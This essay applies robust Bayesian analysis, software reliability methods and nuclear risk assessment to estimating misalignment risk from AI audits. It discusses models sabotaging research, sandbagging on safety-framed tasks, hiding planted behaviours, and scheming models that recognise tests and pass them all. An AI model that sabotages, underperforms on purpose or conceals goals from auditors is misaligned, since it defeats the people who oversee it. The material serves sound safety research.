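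The result extends to quantities with many possible values, such as a failure rate. *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* (DeRoberts and Hartigan, 1981) showed that Bayes' theorem turns an interval of priors into a similar interval of posteriors. *Density Ratio Class Models and Imprecision* (Walter, 2014) describes such a set by a lower and an upper curve, and every prior in the set fits between them after rescaling. Updating multiplies both curves by the likelihood at each point, so the ratio between them stays the same. With only two possibilities, sabotaged and honest, the curves reduce to a lower and an upper limit on the odds.

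This is compatible with a familiar defence of Bayesian methods, which is that priors "wash out" as evidence accumulates. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, describe that claim as a pillar of Bayesian philosophy and contrast it with what can happen in the short run. The claim concerns the difference between the probabilities, while the result here concerns their ratio. After enough clean verdicts, both ends of the interval are close to zero, but one is still about 99 times the other.

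### When the interval becomes useful

The factor of 99 may no longer matter in practice. A developer deciding whether to rely on a piece of research has an acceptance threshold, a probability of sabotage above which the research is not good enough to use. If the top of the interval is below that threshold, everyone whose prior lies in the interval reaches the same decision.

One clean verdict from these auditors lowers the upper end of the range from 50% to 41%, so it settles the decision only for a developer whose threshold lies between those two figures. To lower the upper end to a threshold *t*, the audit's likelihood ratio must be no greater than the odds of *t* divided by the odds of the upper end. If the upper end is 50%, its odds are 1, so this limit is the odds of *t*.

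| Acceptance threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Independent clean verdicts needed at 0.70 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 7 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 13 |

After nine independent clean verdicts, the interval would run from about 0.04% to 3.7%. A single audit could also bring the whole interval below the 5% threshold if it almost never raised a false alarm and missed fewer than about 5% of cases. These requirements depend only on the upper end of the prior. If everyone agreed that the prior was at most 20%, a likelihood ratio of 0.21 would be enough to meet the threshold. A deployer who only wants to know whether the risk is acceptable can therefore ignore arguments about whether the prior should begin at 1% or at 0.01%.

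The last column's weak point is its assumption that audits err independently. For 16 of the 33 separate acts of sabotage in the experiment, no human who audited the transcript caught the sabotage even partially, which suggests that the auditors tended to miss the same things. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* borrows a model of such shared failures from reliability engineering. In that model, some misses have a common cause, such as auditors being built on the same AI model family, and adding auditors of the same kind can't remove them.

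The effect is large. Take an auditor that misses 30% of sabotage and never raises a false alarm. Four independent clean verdicts would cut a 50% prior to 0.8%. If half of the misses have a cause that all the auditors share, four clean verdicts cut it only to about 13%, and a hundred more would hardly lower it further. One auditor with different weaknesses would be worth more than all of them. (Engineers of safety-critical software face a similar problem when they ask what a long run of failure-free tests proves.)

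### An interval from 0 to 1 never moves

An analyst who allows every prior from 0 to 1 to avoid choosing one, perhaps because this seems the most honest way to express ignorance, will have the same range after any audit. A prior of 0 stays at 0 because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero, and a prior of 1 stays at 1.

Removing the two extreme values does not help. Even if the audit is excellent, with a likelihood ratio of 0.0001, a prior of 99.99% becomes a posterior of 50%, and a prior of 99.9999% becomes 99%. Every posterior strictly between 0 and 1 still results from some prior in the set.

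Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove more generally that the generalized Bayes rule, the updating step in robust Bayesian analysis, can't narrow a completely uninformative interval, however strong the data. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls the problem "belief inertia" and lists it as one of two well-known faults in updating sets of probabilities.

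So the analyst has to exclude some priors before the audit. Without limits on the prior, the interval after a clean audit is still 0 to 1, which gives a deployer no information about the risk. The upper limit matters most because it determines how good the audit has to be, and the analyst has to justify it with an argument about misalignment that doesn't depend on the audit.

### When the miss rate is also uncertain

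All of these calculations use a fixed likelihood ratio for the clean verdict. But that ratio is based on one human saboteur, and a misaligned model might be much better or much worse at hiding sabotage. Suppose the miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 35%.

After a clean verdict, the posterior ranges from 0.15%, with a prior of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, to 60%, with a prior of 50% and a miss rate of 100%. After a flag, it ranges from 0% to 72%. Both intervals are wider than the prior interval of 1% to 50%.

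Statisticians call this dilation. In 1993, Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out when it happens, and their 1994 paper, *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, reviews the results with a simple example. A fair coin is tossed twice, and nothing is known about how the second toss depends on the first. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly one half. Once the first result is known, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because the second toss might always match the first or always differ from it.

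The cause in the audit is similar. At a miss rate of 10%, a clean verdict is good evidence of honesty. At a miss rate of 100%, sabotaged transcripts always pass while honest ones pass only 65% of the time, so a clean verdict is evidence of sabotage. An analyst who allows both possibilities doesn't know which way to read the verdict. The second could arise because honest research contains mistakes and dead ends, which look suspicious, while a careful saboteur might produce something tidier.

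The experiment provides some evidence that saboteurs can choose cases where their sabotage is hard to find. The researcher rated how easy each sabotaged transcript would be to audit, and these ratings correlated moderately with how much the auditors found. No human or AI auditor identified any of the sabotage in the cases the researcher expected to be hardest. But auditors were no less suspicious of those transcripts overall, so the miss rate as defined by flags may not have risen. There were too few such cases to be sure.

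The table gives four versions of the calculation, all with the false-alarm rate at 35%.

| Prior | Miss rate | After a clean verdict | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 45% | 0.7% to 41% | 1.6% to 61% |
| Exactly 20% | 10% to 100% | 3.7% to 28% | 0% to 39% |
| 1% to 50% | 10% to 100% | 0.15% to 60% | 0% to 72% |
| 1% to 50% | 10% to 60% | 0.15% to 48% | 1.2% to 72% |

In the second row everyone agrees on the prior, and the audit replaces their single number with a range whether the verdict is clean or a flag. In the last row the interval is still wide, but there is no dilation. The miss rate is always below 65%, the pass rate for honest transcripts, so a clean verdict is always evidence of honesty and a flag is always evidence against it. A clean verdict lowers the top of the interval, and a flag raises the bottom. Wasserman and Seidenfeld give the same condition: dilation cannot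 happen when the direction of the dependence is certain. An auditor could therefore rule out dilation with a fairly rough experiment, provided it showed that the miss rate is below the pass rate for honest work.

If the direction is uncertain, the size of that uncertainty relative to the uncertainty about the prior matters. This makes a difference when the interval represents particular people. Suppose an optimist has a prior of 1% and trusts the audit (a 10% miss rate), while a pessimist has a prior of 50% and thinks it useless against sabotage (a 100% miss rate). After a clean verdict their posteriors are 0.15% and 60%, further apart than before. After a flag they are 2.6% and 0%, because the pessimist believes that auditors flag only honest work. The flag almost eliminates their disagreement, so this isn't dilation. The 72% in the table combines the pessimist's prior with the optimist's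 trust in the audit, and perhaps nobody holds both. A report that lets every input vary freely should state whether anyone believes the combination behind each end of its interval.

Dilation troubles statisticians because it seems to make information harmful, whereas a standard Bayesian result holds that free information is always worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention two researchers who encountered dilation in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that caused it, which for AI would mean skipping the audit.

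Constantinos Goutis, the discussant of their paper, offers a better reading, in which dilation reveals uncertainty that was already present and adds none. The analyst in the second row never knew how sabotage and verdicts were related, but that ignorance did not affect the figure of 20% until a verdict arrived. An analyst who holds any single set of assumptions also learns something from the audit and loses nothing, though what they learn depends on the assumptions. For example, with a prior of 50% and a miss rate of 100%, the posterior is 60% after a clean verdict and 0% after a flag. Since 83% of verdicts would be clean, the average posterior is 50%, the same as the prior.

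Other updating rules can avoid dilation, but they have faults of their own. Gong and Meng illustrate this with the puzzle of the three prisoners. One of the prisoners A, B and C, chosen at random, will be paroled and the others executed, so A's chance of parole is one third. A guard who knows the outcome names either B or C as a prisoner who will be executed. If A is to be paroled, the guard could name either, and nobody knows which he would prefer. Whichever name he gives, the generalized Bayes rule dilates A's chance from one third to a range of 0 to one half, Dempster's rule raises it to exactly one half, and the Geometric rule lowers it to zero.

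Anyone who bet by either of the alternative rules would be certain to lose money, because the rule changes the probability in the same direction whatever the guard says. In a safety report, either rule could likewise lower the estimated risk after a clean audit and also after a flag. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one motive for studying rules that narrow an interval instead. Gong and Meng find automatic narrowing just as unsettling, since a value that any possible evidence would exclude should have been excluded at the start. The generalized Bayes rule is the safer choice for an audit report, but readers need to know whether the interval's width comes from the audit or from doubt about its miss rate.

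### Measuring the miss rate on planted behaviours

Experiments on models with planted behaviours have produced a range nearly as wide as 10% to 100%. The largest, *AuditBench*, uses 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The models were also trained not to confess, with either a weaker or a stronger form of that training.

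The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, with or without extra tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if a second AI model judged any of the guesses to be right. The team ran each combination of model and tools 16 times. The next table uses four of the results and treats every failure as a clean audit. It also assumes no false alarms, so it shows the strongest evidence a clean audit could have given against a hidden behaviour.

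| Audit | Success rate | Miss rate | A 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% | 64.5% | 39% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 42.0% | 30% |
| Best tool, easiest kind of model | 86.6% | 13.4% | 12% |
| Average over tools, hardest kind of model | 22.2% | 77.8% | 44% |

The best tool had the audited model continue varied openings as plain text, without the usual chat format. The models that were easiest to audit had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The hardest had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training, and on these no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. This supports reporting a range of miss rates, because an average over all 56 models depends on how many of each kind the team built.

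Interpretability tools helped less than the access they require might suggest. Across five of them, the success rate on the easiest models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they slightly lowered the agent's success rate, by between 3 and 4 points. The gain was much larger on one easy model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into recognisable features. It succeeded in 15 by forcing the opening words of the model's reply, a method that doesn't read internal activity.

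The success rates cannot be turned into true likelihood ratios, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and there is no innocent group for comparison. An agent that always offers ten guesses would offer ten for an innocent model too. Suppose the best tool's agent "found" something in 30% of innocent models. Its clean audits would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.42/0.70, or 0.60. If it did so in 58% of them, the ratio would be 1, and a clean audit would be no evidence either way, even though the success rate would still be 58%. One of the interpretability methods did produce false leads. It adjusted models' internal activity to make them more honest, and the models often confessed to misalignment they did not have. The agent followed these leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

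Earlier experiments used people as auditors. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, which *AuditBench* describes briefly, three of four teams that did not know what was hidden found a model's concealed objective. One failure in four is weak evidence about the miss rate, with a 95% interval from below 1% to about 81%. Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents on the same model, which made the test repeatable. Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could distinguish models that deliberately underperform from innocent decoys, and found that questioning the models from outside was not enough. Decoys allow an experiment to measure false alarms, as the honest transcripts did in the sabotage study.

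The hardest part to judge is how closely planted behaviours resemble natural ones. *AuditBench* warns that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a network, so its models may be easier to audit than ones whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and growing steadily more enthusiastic, also show up in ordinary conversation, which makes them easier to find than scheming. Both points suggest that the natural miss rate is higher than the measured one. The choice of auditor suggests the opposite, since Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models a developer could now use.

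Natural cases have started to appear. The sabotage study reports that OpenAI found its models withholding help on internal safety research without disclosing it, and found that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise matched tasks. Auditors could be tested on cases like these without anyone planting a behaviour. But a natural case becomes available only after somebody has noticed it, so a collection of them would leave out the best-hidden ones, and the miss rate measured on it would probably be too low.

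## Safety-critical software: the least favourable prior that fits the evidence

Engineers who assess the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor face a problem similar to an AI auditor's. The software must almost never fail, tests usually find no failures, and the engineers must decide how much that result proves. Like AI auditors, they disagree about priors. Some handle this with a form of robust Bayesian analysis, in which they search a set of priors for the one least favourable to the safety claim, then check whether the claim is still good enough under that prior.

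### Updating a set of priors

James Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, such as the prior. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes a strict version of Berger's position, that an answer is good only if all reasonable priors and models of the data would give roughly the same one. The analyst therefore updates a whole set of priors. If the lowest and highest posteriors are close, the choice of prior within the set hardly matters.

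The simplest set is an interval prior. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied a set for analysts who have a best guess but suspect that it is partly wrong. Every prior in the set has the form

**π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq**

where π₀ is the base prior, q is some other prior (the "contamination") and ε is the share of error that the analyst thinks possible. Suppose the base prior for misalignment is 2% and ε is 10%. The lowest prior in the set comes from a contamination that rules out misalignment, which leaves 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%. The highest comes from one that is certain of misalignment, which adds the full 10% and gives 11.8%. Most of the extra width is above 2%, because a prior that starts near zero has little room to fall. The clean audit that took a prior of exactly 2% down to 0.64% turns this range into 0.58% to 4.1%.

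With only two possibilities, misaligned or aligned, this set is another interval. It is much larger when the unknown is a quantity, such as the probability that a program fails each time someone uses it. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10,000 is a smooth base prior for that probability, with a mean of about 1 in 10,000. After 3,000 uses without a failure, this prior gives a chance of about 2 in a million that the failure probability exceeds 1 in 1,000. If 10% of the prior could be anything, the worst contamination puts that 10% just above 1 in 1,000, and the chance becomes 0.71%, about 3,000 times higher.

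Few people would believe in such a spike. Berger and Berliner also considered smaller sets of priors. One of these contains only priors with a single peak, which would exclude the spike and narrow the range. Sivaganesan and Berger calculated how far the posterior mean and variance can move when the contamination must have a single peak. The analyst has to justify restrictions like these, just as they would have to justify an upper limit on an interval prior.

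For a third kind of set, the analyst states only how much probability the prior puts in each of several ranges, for example 90% below 1 in 10,000. The set contains every distribution that matches those amounts, however it spreads the probability within each range. Reliability engineers mostly use sets of this kind.

### The worst prior for a claim

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish robustness from conservatism. Robust analysis compares the two ends of the range, because the gap shows how much the prior matters. A conservative assessment needs only the unfavourable end, and the assessor asks whether that value is acceptable. (Whether a deployer should decide by the worst case is a separate question.)

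The conservative version is called conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). Researchers including Littlewood, Strigini and Zhao have since applied it to software that may contain no faults, to replacements for older systems and to self-driving cars. It was originally developed for software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor protection system, where a demand is any occasion when conditions in the reactor require a shutdown. X is the unknown probability that the software fails on a random demand.

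An assessor usually knows something about X before testing starts, from analysis of the code, the quality of the development process or the record of similar systems. That knowledge seldom justifies a complete prior distribution, which would assign a probability to every possible range of X. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the statements about X that the evidence supports. It then uses the prior that agrees with those statements and gives the claim the least support.

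In the basic case, the assessor is 90% sure that X is at most 1 in 10,000, which was the developers' goal. The assessor needs to establish the weaker claim that X is at most 1 in 1,000. The software then handles *n* demands without a failure. If the demands are independent, software with failure probability *x* does this with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ.

Finding the worst prior takes two steps. The first is to place the 90% of probability that lies between zero and 1 in 10,000. All of it supports the claim, so the worst prior puts it where it counts least. Within that range, a clean record is least probable at 1 in 10,000, so the whole 90% goes there.

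The other 10% can lie anywhere above 1 in 10,000. Any part of it at or below 1 in 1,000 would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all above that limit. It also puts the 10% as close to the limit as possible, because software just above the limit is more likely to pass the tests than software far above it, so a clean record is weaker evidence against it.

Write θ for the initial confidence, *g* for the goal and *b* for the claimed limit. Bayes' rule then gives

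**lowest confidence = θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]**

After 1,000 failure-free demands, the first term is 0.9 × 0.905, or 0.814, and the second is 0.1 × 0.368, or 0.037. The confidence is 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or about 95.7%. Every other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives a confidence at least this high.

| Failure-free demands | Lowest confidence, starting from 90% | Lowest confidence, starting from 50% |
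|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 94% |

Nobody thinks that X must be either exactly 1 in 10,000 or just above 1 in 1,000. Salako and Muhammad say that the assessor's beliefs are the statements that define the set of priors, and that the worst prior does not represent them. They also stress that a prior is conservative only in relation to a claim. If the claim changes from a limit on X to the chance of surviving the next thousand demands, the worst prior changes too.

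### How many tests a disagreement costs

In odds, the same result is

**lowest odds = θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − *g*)/(1 − *b*)]ⁿ**

Each failure-free demand multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. The likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply, so 1,000 demands multiply the odds by 2.5, 3,000 by 15 and 10,000 by about 8,100. One clean verdict from the human auditors in the sabotage experiment provided about as much evidence as 400 of these demands. Software engineers can collect far stronger evidence because they can run thousands of demands in a simulator.

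The assessor who began at 90% has nine times the odds of the one who began at 50%. That ratio stays the same as long as they agree on the likelihoods, but testing makes the difference unimportant. The next table gives the number of failure-free demands needed to bring each assessor's lowest confidence to 99%.

| Initial confidence | Failure-free demands needed for 99% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 50% | 5,103 |
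| 1% | 10,206 |

Even an assessor who starts out almost sure that the software misses its goal needs only about four times as many demands as one who starts at 90%. Assessors who disagree about the prior can therefore discuss the testing budget instead, and that question is much easier to settle.

Testing can raise the lowest confidence only if the assessor starts with some confidence, for the same reason that an interval prior of 0 to 1 never moves. The goal must also be stricter than the claim, as it is in the basic case, where the assessor has already said that the software is probably ten times better than it needs to be. If the assessor could say only that X is 90% likely to be at most 1 in 1,000, the worst prior would put both points at practically the same value. Good and bad software would then pass the tests equally often, so the lowest confidence would stay at 90% even after a million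 demands.

### Predictions, failures and fixes

An operator may care less about X than about whether the software will work for the rest of its life. Salako and Muhammad solve this version of the problem for any number of ranges. The assessor gives the probability that X lies in each range, and the method finds the lowest probability, consistent with those judgements, that the software will handle the next *m* demands. In the worst prior, each range's probability is again concentrated at a single point. When the tests record no failures, that point is the one closest to a critical value of X, which is the value itself in the range that contains it and the nearer end in each of the others. Software near the critical value is reliable enough to have passed the tests but unreliable enough that it may fail within the next *m* demands.

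Salako and Muhammad also calculated how much more testing this caution requires. A standard Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from zero to one as equally plausible, needs 4,602 failure-free demands to show a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and searched for the worst prior that matched them. The requirement rose about tenfold, to 46,861, because they left the shape of the prior within each range unspecified. Dividing the prior more finely would bring the answer back towards the standard one.

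If the assessor has stated probabilities for only two ranges of X, one recorded failure reduces the lowest predicted reliability to zero, however many successes surround it. The worst prior puts the lower range's probability at exactly X = 0, which the failure rules out, and the remaining probability can then be close to certain failure. The assessor needs at least three ranges to avoid this, and so needs evidence that the software is very reliable but imperfect.

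Developers who find a failure normally fix the fault and start the test count again. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, is more conservative. Under the uniform prior, one failure raises the requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229. The same rule would apply to a developer who finds a worrying behaviour in an audit, retrains the model and audits it again. Counting only the second audit assumes that the retraining removed the problem and did not just teach the model to hide it.

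### When tests may not be independent

All of these calculations multiply likelihoods, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow the assessor to doubt independence. They use a model by Klotz that has a second parameter besides the failure probability X, the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if λ equals X, and both failures and successes cluster if λ is higher. If λ is 1, the first result repeats forever, so software with failure probability *x* passes any number of tests with probability 1 − *x*. Software with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 would then pass a billion tests with a probability of almost 99.99%.

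To see the effect on the basic case, suppose the assessor is again 90% sure of the goal but has a 5% doubt, φ, that successive tests are positively correlated. The worst prior gives this 5% to software just above the claimed limit whose tests are perfectly correlated. The other 5% of unfavourable probability remains independent, and the formula becomes

**lowest confidence = θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + φ(1 − *b*) + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]**

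The new term, φ(1 − *b*), does not shrink as the number of tests grows.

| Failure-free demands | Certain that tests are independent | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| 2,200 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| 3,000 | 99.3% | 92.7% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 86.9% |
| 30,000 | over 99.99% | 47% |

The confidence never reaches 93%, and after about 2,200 demands, further successes lower it. Software that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 independent tests without a failure, but it would almost always do so if the tests were perfectly correlated. A very long run without failures therefore becomes evidence that the tests are correlated.

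Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall in confidence for three imaginary assessors with smooth priors, so the pattern doesn't depend on the worst prior, which puts the whole 90% at the goal itself. A practical engineer would object to that prior because it rules out software much better than 1 in 10,000, which is probably what 30,000 successes indicate. The three assessors' initial confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000 was 60%, 63% and 83%, and each had a 5% doubt about correlation in either direction. Their lowest confidence tracked the standard result at first, then peaked and fell towards zero. If the prior gives no probability to perfect software, any doubt about positive correlation eventually causes this fall. Doubt about negative correlation made no visible difference, since a run without failures is evidence against it.

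These numbers are realistic for the industry. In the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power plant, the target failure probability was 1 in 1,000 for the software-based primary protection system and 1 in 10,000 for the hardwired secondary one. Showing with 99% confidence that a failure probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 independent failure-free tests under standard statistics.

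The conclusion is more favourable if the software might have no faults at all. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the software is perfect, the lowest confidence levels off at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05 × 0.999), or about 94.7%. The two remaining explanations are perfect software and perfectly correlated tests. More clean tests cannot distinguish them, so the assessor has to examine the tests themselves. The tests may be too easy, the procedure that generates them may never produce the inputs on which the software fails, or the checker may miss failures.

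A few failures can also help. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao show that a failure followed by a long run of successes rules out perfect correlation, after which confidence can approach certainty. In their self-driving car example, a record with some fatal accidents eventually supports the safety claim better than a spotless one, although each accident greatly increases the distance the cars must drive. Similarly, because current models visibly oversell their work and cheat, an AI audit that found no such behaviour would itself seem faulty. Finding it would show that the audit can detect ordinary misconduct, though not that it can detect a concealed goal. The Klotz model doesn't make this distinction, because it treats all failures as the same kind.

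### Applying the method to AI models

Researchers have begun to use sets of priors on language models, though not to estimate misalignment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure. It divides the tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and the domains into subdomains, so that results in Python inform the estimate for C++ but not for law. It updates a set of priors at each level and reports a band of posterior distributions.

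They introduce the idea with a coin that landed heads in three of ten flips. Suppose each prior in the set carries as much weight as two flips, and the priors put the chance of heads anywhere from 20% to 80%. The ten flips narrow this range to between 28% and 38%, and a thousand flips with 300 heads would narrow it to between 30.0% and 30.1%. A developer that wants to know how often a model writes faulty code can collect data on this scale, so the choice of prior soon stops mattering.

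The method has two requirements that a misalignment audit would struggle to meet. One is an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Test inputs must occur with the same frequencies, or the failure rate in testing will differ from the rate in deployment. Auditors deliberately look for unusual situations in which a model might reveal a bad goal, which is a sensible way to find problems but does not measure the failure rate in deployment. The tests may omit the situation that matters most, such as when a model has access to its own weights and nobody is watching. Deployment also changes as users connect a model to new tools, so an audit of last month's use may be a poor guide to next month's.

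Reliability engineers can partly account for changes in use. Littlewood and colleagues showed in 2020 how an old record can support a claim about a new system, or about the same system in a new environment, when there is evidence that the new situation is no worse. Anthropic's argument from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 has this form, without the mathematics, and is only as strong as the evidence that the new situation is no worse.

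The other requirement is that the tests be independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their method to tasks that each start in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. They say that long conversations and agentic work, in which one step affects the next, violate this assumption and need a different kind of statistical model. A scheming AI would have the most opportunity to do harm in those settings. Even separate sessions don't guarantee independence, since auditors often build hundreds of scenarios from a few templates and use one AI model to judge them all.

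For scheming, the correlated case is close to the main hypothesis, because a model that conceals its goal and recognises every test will pass them all, like software with λ equal to 1. Mythos Preview's private reasoning about possible tests shows that a model can recognise tests, but not that this changed its behaviour. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Suppose the prior probability of scheming is 2% and aligned models always pass. A schemer either recognises every test and never shows a sign of its goal, or has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing one in each run, independently of the other runs. The table gives the probability of scheming after clean runs.

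| Chance that a schemer recognises every test | After 3,000 clean runs | After any number of clean runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.29% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

If there is a 10% chance that a schemer would recognise every test, clean runs can reduce the odds of scheming by at most a factor of ten, however many there are. Two people who accept that 10% but start with priors of 2% and 20% for scheming can never get below 0.20% and 2.4% respectively. The result is therefore prior-dominated even after a million runs, which could not happen in the basic software case. A developer would then gain more from a test that the model is less likely to recognise than from another ten thousand runs of the usual kind.

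In a related criticism, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* to safety cases that call a model safe to deploy because its developer tested it and found no problems. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are one step among many. They acknowledge that some work on AI safety cases discusses development, but say it does so briefly.

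In conservative Bayesian inference, the initial confidence θ has to come from something other than the tests, usually evidence about development. AI developers have some evidence of this kind, such as reviews of whether training tasks reward deception. But they can't analyse a trained network the way engineers can analyse a short shutdown program, so a confidence of 90% in a strict goal is harder to defend. Eliciting the initial statements is difficult even for ordinary software, and Salako and Muhammad concede that claims of extremely high reliability will depend strongly on them.

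Evidence from outside the tests can also reduce φ, the doubt about whether the tests are independent. In the example of possibly perfect software, cutting that doubt from 5% to 1% raises the ceiling on confidence from 94.7% to 98.9%. An AI developer could try to reduce this doubt by testing whether its models can tell audits from real use, and by comparing how they behave when they think they are being audited with how they behave when they think they are in real use.

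## Nuclear plant risk assessment: tornado diagrams and their limits

Engineers can test a reactor's shutdown program on thousands of simulated demands, but they can't measure the frequency of meltdowns by experiment. Instead, they use probabilistic risk assessment. They divide possible accidents into chains of events, such as a loss of outside power followed by the failure of a backup generator, then estimate the probability of each event and combine the results. An estimate of residual misalignment risk has the same form, but with far fewer events and much weaker data for each one.

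### How reporting uncertainty became a requirement

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, was the first assessment of this kind to cover whole commercial plants. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction. The study's public summary compared the danger from nuclear plants with other hazards, including meteorites.

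In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to NRC that it could not determine whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but that his team had greatly understated the uncertainty in them. The panel blamed thin data, weak statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty through the calculation. It still thought the method sound and wanted NRC to use it more. In January 1979 NRC accepted these findings and withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

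Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, and this ranking held up better than the team's error margins.

Error margins that are too narrow also make the estimated mean risk too low. Rasmussen's figures were medians, with half the probability on either side. Suppose the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and 90% of the probability lies within a factor of five of 1 in 20,000. The mean is then about 1 in 12,400. If the factor is thirty, the mean rises to about 1 in 2,400, although the median is the same. Anthropic's August rating could likewise have risen because uncertainty grew around an unchanged central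 case.

NRC took decades to turn the panel's criticism into detailed instructions. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment in all regulatory matters where the methods and data allowed. In July 1998 it issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers the use of risk estimates when a plant's owner wants to change its licence (NRC, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*). The industry's standard required analysts to identify their uncertainties but gave no method. An advisory committee asked for one in 2003, and NRC published it in 2009. The current edition is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017).

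NRC has since relaxed its rules on method. Under Part 53, its new licensing framework for advanced reactors, applicants can use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination, as Nuclear News' *ANS webinar explores systematic risk evaluations* (2026) reported in September. The preamble still requires applicants to address uncertainties, according to slides in the American Nuclear Society's *A Perspective on Systematic Risk Evaluations* (2026). In August NRC asked for public comment on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which would tell its reviewers how to assess both kinds of evaluation.

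### Finding the assumptions that could change a decision

The current version of NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* (January 2018), uses core damage frequency as its main measure. This is the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. NRC will consider a change that raises this frequency by less than 1 in a million, whether or not the owner has calculated the plant's total core damage frequency. For an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the owner must show that the total is below 1 in 10,000. NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

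The owner compares the mean of the calculated risk with these limits, then deals with three types of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as how often a pump fails. Analysts give each number a probability distribution and carry the distributions through to the result, so the mean already includes this uncertainty. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent things such as operator behavior in an emergency. Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the analysis leaves out.

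Drouin and colleagues describe how to find the modelling assumptions that matter to a decision. Suppose a plant's owner wants permission to keep a backup diesel generator out of service for longer during repairs. The analysts list the assumptions in the plant's risk model and keep those relevant to the request. The generator is needed when the plant loses outside power, so they can usually set aside assumptions about other accidents. They also remove any assumption that rests on a consensus model, meaning one that has a public basis, is peer reviewed and is widely used.

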